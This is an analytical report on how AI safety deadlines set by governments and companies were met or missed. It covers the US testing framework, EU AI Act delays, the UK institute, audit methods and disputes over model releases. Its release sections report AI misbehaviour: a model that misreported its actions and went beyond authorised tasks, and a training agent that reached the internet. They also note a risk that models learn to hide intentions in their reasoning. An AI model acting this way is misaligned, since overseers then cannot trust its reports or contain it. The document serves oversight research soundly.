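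The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 42 days after the order (National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*). That was 12 days after the signed order's deadline, but 48 days before the deadline in the draft. On a lenient definition of "formed", the delay was at most 12 days, since the agencies may have formed the clearinghouse before the announcement.

Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative* notes that when Gold Eagle launched, the White House said the initiative was already receiving and sorting reports, but didn't say which agency ran it from day to day, which companies took part or how it decided what to fix first. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) reported on 17 August that CISA and the Treasury had launched a tool to spot duplicate reports and help validate them. Under a stricter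 definition that requires a clearinghouse to have such a tool, the delay grows to about 46 days.

### A deadline that outsiders can't check

The testing framework was due on Saturday 1 August. On Monday 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, an official said the work had finished on schedule. The White House wouldn't say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

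An announcement like this proves very little. The order calls for three things: a way for developers to find out whether a model is covered, a way to give the government access for up to 30 days with their secrets protected, and a joint process for choosing trusted partners. If the White House published the framework, anyone could compare it with that list in an afternoon. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the framework is complete or only a short outline.

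The agencies may also have departed from the order, which told them to design the framework "with AI developers". Semafor reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta hadn't seen the details before a briefing on 4 August, three days after the deadline. Officials may have consulted the companies earlier without showing them the result. If they didn't consult them, the framework belongs under "met in reduced form".

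Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, since publishing them would help people train models to pass them and could show attackers what the government can detect. Those risks don't explain why the rest of the framework is secret. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the government could safely publish its definition of a covered model and its general criteria. It adds that a secret process invites suspicion of favouritism whether officials approve a model or block it.

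Another problem with the threshold for covered models is that the NSA both sets it and decides which models cross it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that research centres already working for the Defense Department check the NSA's standards, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Liu thinks the extra step is manageable because these centres have secure facilities, suitable staff and existing contracts, though it would still use up part of a 30-day window.

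Use of the framework is equally hard to track because it was still unpublished on 10 September, and neither the government nor the companies have to release results or even say whether they took part (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The week before, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive". So the government was reviewing at least one model within about five weeks of the deadline, but Altman's remark doesn't show what the reviewers tested or whether they had enough time.

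Since then the administration has added bodies and pledges without making the framework more transparent. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said the force was considering how the government could verify companies' safety claims itself, perhaps through outside auditors (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). The government also hasn't explained how it will monitor the voluntary accord six companies signed in September. On 9 October, Liu was still asking for published criteria.

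A bill that two members of Congress introduced on 10 November would make the reviews compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access before release, and the NSA would have 30 days to finish, or 60 with an extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a developer could go ahead if the government missed the time limit. This would make the deadline much easier to check, because the developer would know the exact day an answer was due. But if the NSA had too few testers to finish on time, a developer could release a model without a completed review.

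New York State launched its own testing programme the same day, with more than 80 scientists. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the scientists can study only what companies disclose publicly. The programme therefore adds expertise but does not provide access to unreleased models.

### Late standards in the European Union

The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, took effect in August 2024 and has public deadlines for most of its parts, so it is easier to score than the American order.

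| Item | Planned date | Actual or new date | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | 30 April 2025 | Last quarter of 2026, by the plan of October 2025 | At least 17 months |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 69 days |
| National authorities | 2 August 2025 | Many countries late | Varies |
| Enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
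| High-risk rules for sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk rules for regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can meet their duties under the Act. The duties began on 2 August 2025 as planned, but the code was just over two months late, so developers had the finished code for 23 days before that date instead of 92.

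A year later, on 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The American and British institutes lack this power. It took effect on time because the date was already in the law and nobody had to finish anything first. Having the power doesn't guarantee having the people and tests needed to use it, so the on-time start is little indication of how many models the Commission can evaluate.

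The high-risk rules apply to AI systems that help make decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and to AI that keeps products like lifts and machinery safe. The Act requires companies to make these systems appropriately accurate and secure, and technical standards are meant to turn this requirement into methods engineers can follow. A company that follows the standards can presume it complies with the law.

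The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. Their committees consist of experts from companies, universities and other organisations who have to reach consensus. The two bodies received the request in May 2023, a year before the final text of the Act existed, so for half of the available time the requirements could still change. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

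In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules because the standards weren't ready and many countries had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce them. The Commission then missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Under its proposal, the rules would have started once it confirmed that the standards were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Lawmakers dropped that condition and kept the two dates. Companies can now plan around fixed dates, but if the standards are late again, the EU will again have to choose between applying the rules without them and postponing.

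Whether the postponement was justified depends on how much companies need the standards. The Act lets them show compliance in other ways, so the original date was legally workable, and the delay means people who apply for jobs or loans will wait 16 months longer for protection. But large companies can pay lawyers to work out what "appropriately accurate" means far more easily than small ones. Without standards, regulators would also have had to judge each system from scratch, and some countries might not have a regulator yet.

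### What causes the delays

A shortage of money limits how many models the US centre can test, but it can't explain most of what happened in 2026. The centre kept evaluating models after it stopped publishing, so it could evidently afford to produce the assessments. Money matters more for Gold Eagle, which the order created "subject to the availability of appropriations". The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury hadn't specifically asked for money for it in 2027.

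The ordinary US federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year. The UK institute has advertised senior technical jobs at up to about £145,000 (roughly $193,000), more than half of it a special allowance on top of the normal civil service salary. The leading AI companies pay far more than either. Low pay probably slows hiring in both countries, though perhaps more in the US, where most of those companies are based. But the two government pay ceilings are so close that pay can't account for a threefold difference in staff. Job security may matter too. By the autumn of 2026, the US centre had lost two directors in four months, and Transformer suggests that a permanent place in law would help it recruit.

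**Changes of political direction** did the most damage to the US centre. Between April and June, the White House removed one director, took down the testing agreements, stopped the public reports and gave the main roles in a new testing process to other agencies. This left the centre with less public capacity, though its staff and budget stayed roughly the same. Political attention can also speed up testing, since alarm over Mythos first turned a hands-off administration towards it.

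**Dependence on other bodies** explains most of the EU's delays. The Commission could write to CEN and CENELEC but couldn't make their committees agree, and it couldn't appoint regulators for 27 countries. The American order has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because three departments share responsibility for the testing framework and have to consult several other offices. Gold Eagle also depends on companies being willing to report flaws. The law that protects companies when they share such information was due to expire 11 weeks after Gold Eagle launched, according to the National Law Review.

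### How the UK built its institute quickly

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. In the taskforce's first progress report, that September, he wrote that the department had employed only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. The taskforce became a permanent institute in November, at the UK's AI safety summit. A year later, the institute and its American counterpart published a joint test of an Anthropic model, which they had carried out before the model's release.

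Several things made this possible. The government committed the money before the taskforce had a team, so Hogarth could make job offers without waiting for a budget round. He reported directly to the prime minister, which helped when the taskforce needed something from another department. The special allowance let the taskforce pay more than the normal civil service scale permitted. Ministers also wanted something to show by the summit, and companies that wanted to take part in it had a reason to offer access.

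The institute also escaped the political upheaval that hurt its American counterpart. The government that took office in July 2024 changed the institute's name and emphasis but kept its staff and work. A vacancy in the top job doesn't seem to have seriously hampered it either. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. The institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, so its findings can reach decision-makers directly.

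The UK institute is evidence that a government can build testing capacity quickly, but not that it can do so by a promised date. The UK set few public deadlines for the institute, so there is no on-time rate to compare with the EU's. The institute was testing unreleased models within about 18 months of the taskforce's launch, partly because the UK skipped legislation. The EU got its enforcement powers more than five years after the Commission first proposed the AI Act. However, the Commission can now fine a company that refuses to hand over a model, while the UK institute has no power to compel access.

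## How stated timelines are checked

Testing institutes examine models, so checking whether a company kept its promises falls mostly to researchers, nonprofits and forum users. They usually have only public documents to work from. Two careful checkers can judge the same promise differently if they disagree about what counts as evidence or when the promised period began, so it helps to settle both points before the deadline.

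### An audit in six steps

Anthropic's policy proposal on evaluators who work inside AI companies is due on 15 December 2026. An outsider could audit it as follows:

1. **Save the original wording.** Companies edit their pages, and Meta replaced its framework in 2025 without changing the version number, so the auditor should keep a dated copy. Software can do this for many companies at once. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib*, a collection that volunteers maintain, checked the terms of 48 AI services twice a day between September 2023 and December 2025.
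2. **Fix the deliverable, the event that starts the clock and the due date.** The auditor should decide in advance that a proposal which leaves out who pays the evaluators, or what protects their independence, would count as "met in reduced form". The due date is fixed, so no event has to start the clock.
3. **Choose the evidence.** A published document is enough here. For Anthropic's central records of AI development, due on 1 January, the public may see only the company's own statement, and the auditor has to decide beforehand whether to accept it.
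4. **Assign an outcome.** Two people should label the promise separately, then compare their labels.
5. **Let the company answer.** It may have done work that outsiders couldn't see. In December 2024 the Brennan Center (2025), an American law and policy institute, gave Amazon about four weeks to comment on its voluntary AI commitments. Amazon replied that unexpected absences had held up the information and promised an answer by the following Tuesday. An auditor therefore needs a cut-off date for replies, and should publish each reply next to the verdict.
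6. **Publish the full list.** It should include the promises that the company kept and those not yet due, because a list of failures has no denominator.

### What the existing scorecards measure

The middle steps took a lot of work in Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 White House commitments. Two researchers separately answered the study's 30 questions for each company, 480 answers in all. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and gave a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 answers (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

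Two people who knew the material well disagreed on about one answer in four. At that rate, they would disagree on one or two of the six goals on Anthropic's roadmap that have come due, which could change the on-time rate by 17 or 33 percentage points.

The companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, though Apple had signed a year after the first group. The weakest area was the security of model weights. The paper gives two averages for it, 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower one fits the other results. Of the sixteen companies, eleven scored zero, three passed two of the three questions, and the remaining two must have passed one each, for a total of 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%.

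The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4%. The question most closely related to safety capacity was whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. To pass, a company had to name the team and show that it had enough resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection did. The best area, labelling AI-generated audio and images, averaged 92.2%, but several companies passed only because they made no models that generate audio or images.

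None of these figures measures lateness. The White House announced that the companies would act "immediately", but the commitments contained no dates. The researchers also assessed the companies only once, so a company that acted in August 2023 got the same score as one that acted in December 2024.

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index relies more on expert judgement. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. The reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3), ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The nine scores average 1.27, roughly a D+.

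One of the 37 indicators covers the Seoul commitments, but most cover what companies do, whether or not they promised it. The panel still criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause. The institute can't verify what companies report and has to assume that it is true. It publishes the index about twice a year, so comparing two editions can show that a company improved, but not whether it met a deadline in March or missed it by two months.

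The Midas Project's Watchtower monitors changes to AI companies' policies and analyses possible breaches case by case. This is a good way to catch a company that quietly moves a date or narrows a promise. It doesn't measure how often companies meet their deadlines, because that would also require a record of promises they kept without attracting attention.

| Check | What it measures | Does it show lateness? |
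|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Fulfilment of undated commitments by the end of 2024 | No |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practice up to June 2026 | Only roughly, between editions |
| Watchtower | Policy changes and possible breaches | In single cases that have a date |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | Frameworks due by the Paris summit | Yes, for one shared deadline |
| Anthropic's archive of goals | The company's own dated goals | Yes, but the company grades itself |

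### Compliance reviews

A reviewer with access to internal records could answer questions that public documents don't. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) discusses how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own framework. Such a review doesn't assess whether the framework is good enough. It also differs from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which METR judges the company's reasoning about danger.

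The paper describes three ways to do the assessment. Take a promise to publish a risk update within 30 days of deciding that a model needs one:

- **Direct grading.** The reviewer reads the promise as written and judges whether the company kept it. This is quick, but the reviewer has to interpret every vague word alone.
- **A control framework.** The reviewer first turns the promise into specific checks, called controls. Does the company record the day it starts using each model? Does a named person decide whether the model needs an update? Does anyone track the 30 days? The reviewer then looks for proof that each control exists and works.
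- **A maturity framework.** The reviewer identifies the processes behind the promise and rates how well established each one is against a target level. A company that published on time only because one employee happened to remember would get a low rating.

A control framework is the best method for checking deadlines because it produces a dated record that another reviewer can check. Maturity ratings could give earlier warning, since a company with a chaotic process is likely to miss a future deadline even if it met the last one. Homewood and colleagues suggest direct grading for a minimal review and a control framework for more ambitious reviews, which they would repeat every 12 months. On that schedule, a reviewer might not discover a missed deadline for almost a year.

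The case for such reviews rests mainly on research in other industries. Employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and sometimes tell reviewers about problems they hadn't raised with senior managers. But reviews take staff time and create security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access sensitive data from the bank Capital One.

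All three methods look back at what a company has done, but the 2024 grading rubric by Alaga and colleagues includes a test that reviewers could apply before a deadline. The test, called "feasibility", is whether a developer has enough time, money and talent to do what it promises in its framework. In January, a reviewer could have applied it to the invented company that wanted 30 trained testers by December, and seen from the hiring plan that the company would have about 18, though outsiders rarely see such plans.

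By May 2025 Anthropic and G42 had both promised to commission compliance reviews. Neither appears to have published one. Anthropic should have had at least one by now under its yearly schedule, but its policy doesn't require it to publish the result or even to announce that a review took place, so it is unknown whether one did.

At least one outside audit has involved Google DeepMind. AVERI, an auditing nonprofit, did it without payment, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using their models. It isn't clear whether the auditors checked that DeepMind had followed its own framework, so the audit can't be counted as a compliance review.

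### When the clock started for Claude Mythos Preview

Direct grading is difficult when the policy doesn't define the event from which the deadline is counted. This was the central issue in a dispute over Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It required the company to publish a discussion of how a new model changed the analysis in its latest risk report when it "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those the report covered, with no extra time allowed. For a model in internal use, the company had 30 days to publish the discussion after "determining" that the model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

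Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on the day the policy took effect and gave outside partners access some weeks later. On 7 April it announced the model and a project to secure critical software, with partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft. It said that more than 40 other organisations also had access. It published the required discussion the same day.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that this was probably too late. The model's system card quotes the rule on public deployment and states that Mythos Preview is significantly more capable than its predecessor, so Anthropic seems to have treated the April release as public, although ordinary customers still couldn't use the model. The author sees no principled reason to count access for 40 chosen organisations as public but not earlier access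 for some of the world's largest technology companies.

One commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that any member of the public can use the model, so the passage in the system card may be left over from an earlier draft or plan. Another was tired of hearing that people had misunderstood Anthropic's commitments, and thought the company should stop making ambiguous ones. Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered.

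| What starts the clock | Discussion due | Outcome on 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| First access for outside partners | Several weeks before 7 April | Late by several weeks |
| The announcement | 7 April | Met |
| Access for the general public | Not yet due | Published early |
| Decision that the internal model needs a discussion | 26 March at the earliest | Up to 12 days late, or met |

The reading that makes Anthropic exactly on time is the hardest to defend, because it has to treat one group of invited organisations differently from another. The announcement could distinguish the two groups, but then a company could delay its duty by not announcing a release. It is more consistent to count either all outside access, which makes Anthropic several weeks late, or only general access, which means it published before it had to. The promise's wording supports both of these readings, so an auditor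 should mark the promise as disputed and calculate the on-time rate under each.

The rule for internal models left even more to the company, because the deadline ran from Anthropic's own decision that a model needed a discussion, and the policy didn't limit how long that decision could take. Anthropic was 12 days late if it made that decision about Mythos Preview on 24 February, but on time if it did so on 8 March or later. The rule may not have applied at all. Anthropic called the model's alignment risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and the post's author couldn't tell whether such an increase was "significant".

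The author doubts that the delay itself much increased catastrophic risk, and cares about it mainly as a sign of whether Anthropic can follow its own checklist. That seems right. The company did publish a detailed assessment, and the dispute would have been easy to prevent. The author suggests counting any use outside Anthropic as public deployment, and deciding whether a model needs a discussion before staff start using it.

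Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect five days before the announcement, and another revision followed in May. Version 3.4, adopted in July, still doesn't define "publicly deploy" or set a time limit for the decision about internal models.

### Checks inside the company

Employees can see the dates and decisions that outsiders argue about. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic must let staff report possible breaches anonymously and give them more than one person to report to. The company promises to investigate every report and protect the people who make them. The board hears about all reports every quarter, including unfounded ones. Anthropic must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

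The responsible scaling officer's roles can conflict. The officer approves decisions to release models, interprets the policy when its wording is unclear, and is one of the people who receive reports of breaches. If an employee had complained that the Mythos discussion was late, the same officer could have decided what "publicly" meant. As a partial safeguard, the policy requires at least one recipient to be a board member when a complaint concerns the officer's own conduct. In the version Anthropic published in December 2025, such complaints went to the company's president, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

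AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, welcomed the publication. At the time, four of the six major companies it follows hadn't published a full whistleblowing policy. AIWI also cites figures that give employees reason to be careful. Insiders had complained internally first in 75% of successful American securities cases in 2021, and in 95% of documented retaliation cases. These figures describe different groups, so they don't measure the risk of complaining internally, but they suggest that a written promise of protection isn't enough. AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to those reports.

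A breach is also easier to spot if more people see the evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance. In July it reduced this to at least 200 employees, with the rest getting a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it was growing and that some details relevant to its risk assessment were too sensitive to share so widely. This concern is reasonable, and 200 readers is still far more than any outside review has. But fewer people can now notice when a redaction hides a weak argument. For the Mythos update, Anthropic showed the redacted passages to an internal stress-testing team and to its technical employees more broadly, and asked reviewers whether each redaction was justified.

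### When a company must follow its own framework

Employees and nonprofits can complain about a broken promise but can't penalise the company. Williams and Freund point out that US state laws have begun to change this, using frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to comply with it. A company that breaks its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The same maximum penalty applies to misleading statements about compliance, unless the company made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. After a material change to the framework, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change, so an unannounced edit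 like Meta's in 2025 could now break the law.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows the Californian law closely. It raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

The fines are small, since $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets California's revenue threshold. The more useful change may be that an attorney general who sues can demand internal records, which would show when a company started using a model or decided it was risky.

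But the laws enforce only what a company puts in its compliance framework. Anthropic has a compliance framework for Senate Bill 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. The disputed Mythos deadline comes from the voluntary policy, and the roadmap's goals aren't binding either. Unless the compliance framework repeats those dates, missing them doesn't break the law. Companies also have a reason to leave dates out of the compliance framework, since a framework without dates is much harder to violate.

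Vague wording can protect a company in the same way. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the Californian law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework appeared to require. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had complied. Gallagher notes that no independent body was in a position to settle the question. A court could rule on it only if the attorney general brought a case.

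### The advantage of saying nothing

Every method that starts from published promises favours companies that publish few. Suppose one developer announces ten dates and misses four, a second announces two easy ones and meets both, and a third announces none. Journalists can write four critical stories about the first developer and none about the others. An on-time rate is fairer than a count of failures, but it still puts the second developer ahead of the first, with 100% against 60%. The third has no rate, even if it has done the least safety work.

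Disclosure can also expose a developer to criticism when no deadline is involved. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, criticised Anthropic for accidentally letting its training process see some of its models' private reasoning, which could teach them to hide bad intentions there. Redwood also thanked the company for the openness that made the criticism possible. The Mythos dispute also depended on openness, because Anthropic had published both the rule and the day it began using the model. A developer with no such rule could have given partners the same early access without missing any deadline.

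Scorecards like the one by Wang and colleagues can have the opposite bias, because companies lose points for information they don't disclose. This at least gives them a reason to disclose more.

An auditor can reduce both biases by starting from a fixed list of safety measures that every frontier developer should have, such as a framework, a testing schedule and an outside review. For each item, the auditor records whether the company set a date and, if so, what happened. Mistral's missing framework would appear next to xAI's late one. The list should also show how difficult each promise was, so that a company that misses an ambitious date by a week doesn't look worse than one that never set a date.

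## What happens to releases when capacity is late

When a model has been ready before the safety work on it, companies have waited, released the model and reported on its safety later, tested less, read their own rules narrowly, or carried on with safeguards that had gaps. They usually deny having broken a promise, and it is often unclear whether a lack of staff or tests was the cause.

### Waiting

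On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In some tests the model had described its actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but found it hard to do this while keeping the model within limits. The company planned to investigate what had made the model worse and to keep refining it, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

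OpenAI delayed this model because it had run the tests and didn't like the results, not because the tests were late. The decision is good evidence that the company will give up a launch date over a bad result, but little evidence of what it does when it has no result. The delay also cost OpenAI less than it might have, since the company had already released GPT-6 Astra and could keep selling it. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases more generally, but it doesn't say whether the cause is failed tests or unfinished ones.

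Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make that decision. Press accounts don't include the model's scores or a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short or whether a slightly better model would have gone on sale.

OpenAI came closer to waiting for capacity eight days before the Journal's report. On 20 September, an agent in training that should have been offline got onto the internet and used a public chatbot. The company's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and tool use with its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The halt was consistent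 with Lehane's statement on the company's behalf on 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard.

Anthropic waited longer. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, only to selected partners. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, explains that the company held back a general release until the safeguards for Fable 5 were ready. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which is still available by invitation only, but has more of the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Anthropic appears to have waited without a rule requiring it to, since its policy has no threshold for hacking ability and two months earlier it had dropped most of its promise to pause. The wait was only partial, because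 the partners could use the model throughout.

### Releasing first and reporting later

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it the most capable model it had made. It published no system card (or model card, as Google calls it) with the release. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, from a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, gives most of these dates:

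| Date in 2025 | Event | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Anyone can use the "experimental" version for free | 0 |
| 16 April | Google publishes a model card with no mention of outside testers | 22 |
| 28 April | Google adds that "third party external testers" took part, without naming them | 34 |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer report | About 90 |
| 29 August | Fortune reports on a letter of protest from 60 UK lawmakers | 157 |

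Google first said it had published no card because the release was experimental. That may matter inside the company, where an experimental product can still change, but it didn't affect who could use the model. A spokesperson also said that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). If so, the 22-day delay was in reporting, not testing.

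The lawmakers accused Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul, and called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They also objected that the card was minimal and that Google wouldn't say whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google denied breaking its commitments. It said that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Transformer later reported that the institute got access only after the release. That doesn't contradict Google's statement, which didn't include when the institute had done its tests.

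The case against Google is stronger on outside testers than on the late model card. The Seoul text requires companies to assess a model before deploying it but sets no deadline for publishing the results. Even PauseAI says only that the late card violated the "spirit" of that promise. The companies also promised to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risk, and for months Google did not answer direct questions about this. Google could argue that the promise covers its general practice and not each model. The text also lets companies withhold sensitive commercial information from the public, but that exception is hard to apply to the name of a government institute.

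The lawmakers' letter asks Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish its safety reports on a set timetable, and name its outside testers and the dates of their tests. These changes would remove most of the ambiguity and let an outsider measure the next delay directly.

Google's card was late and thin, but readers could at least examine it. OpenAI also published the card for Deep Research, its tool for long online research tasks, weeks after release. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that this was not a frontier model because other OpenAI models did better on many benchmarks. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had run tests for dangerous capabilities, as Nolan reports, but he didn't give any results.

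### Testing less

A company can also keep its release date by giving testers less time. The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to assess its latest models, when they had previously had months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with the new model, o3. METR had about three weeks with o3 and called this a relatively short time.

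OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, thought the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The efficiency argument is plausible, because a computer can run questions in an hour when the same work once took a team a week, but it depends on how much efficiency OpenAI would need.

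Suppose that testers take 60 days on average to find a hidden dangerous ability, and that they are equally likely to find it on any day if they haven't found it yet. The chance of finding it within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−t/60):

| Time allowed | Chance of finding it | Chance if testing is five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 11% | 44% |
| 21 days | 30% | 83% |
| 180 days | 95% | Almost 100% |

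Testing would have to be about 26 times as fast for one week to match six months. Automation may make this possible for fixed sets of questions, but this is much less likely for work that depends on a person thinking of a new way to attack the model, or for laboratory trials with volunteers. The 60-day average is invented, and a company that knows from earlier models where to look would need less time, so the table can't show that OpenAI's tests were too short. It does suggest that the length of a test matters a lot when testers don't know what to look for.

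By September 2026, however, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation of GPT-6 Astra before staff could use the model more widely inside the company, according to Lehane.

In the most recent example of reduced testing, Anthropic had not put its unreleased Model 2 through the full set of tests it runs before a public release, according to The Next Web's account of the August 2026 risk report. Anthropic says Model 2 is one of the exploratory models it routinely trains and doesn't intend to release. Staff nevertheless used it "heavily" for coding, work with agents and data generation, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

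Anthropic reviewed the model before internal use, but the review was much shorter than the one before a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among senior staff and others with a stake in the decision. Mowshowitz notes that most or all of the evidence in such a review comes from earlier versions of the model. As a precaution, the company first used Model 2 only where it had better controls.

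A shorter review makes sense for some risks. A model that never leaves the company can't help a member of the public make a weapon, so tests of public misuse can wait. But a misaligned model could do damage inside the company, by sabotaging safety research or tampering with its successors. Tests for that are most useful before staff start relying on the model, which is when Anthropic had the least time for them.

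### Reading the rule narrowly

In three disputes, a company appeared to break its own safety framework by releasing a model, then argued that the rule did not apply. Gallagher describes all three for the Midas Project, which made the accusations. The companies' replies come from her account, which may leave out some of what they said.

**GPT-5.3-Codex**, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for hacking ability. Critics argued that under OpenAI's framework, this rating called for safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model itself pursuing the wrong ends. In the safety report's introduction, OpenAI says it is activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it concedes that they may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

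OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the misalignment safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. That distinction has some logic, since a model that can hack only under a person's direction is mainly a misuse problem. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

A bigger problem is that OpenAI said it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depend on a finding that it can't yet make reliably, so a missing test makes release easier. A cautious company would assume that the model is capable of long-range autonomy until a test shows otherwise.

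On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer reasoning before it answers. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had done additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

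A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. If so, people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

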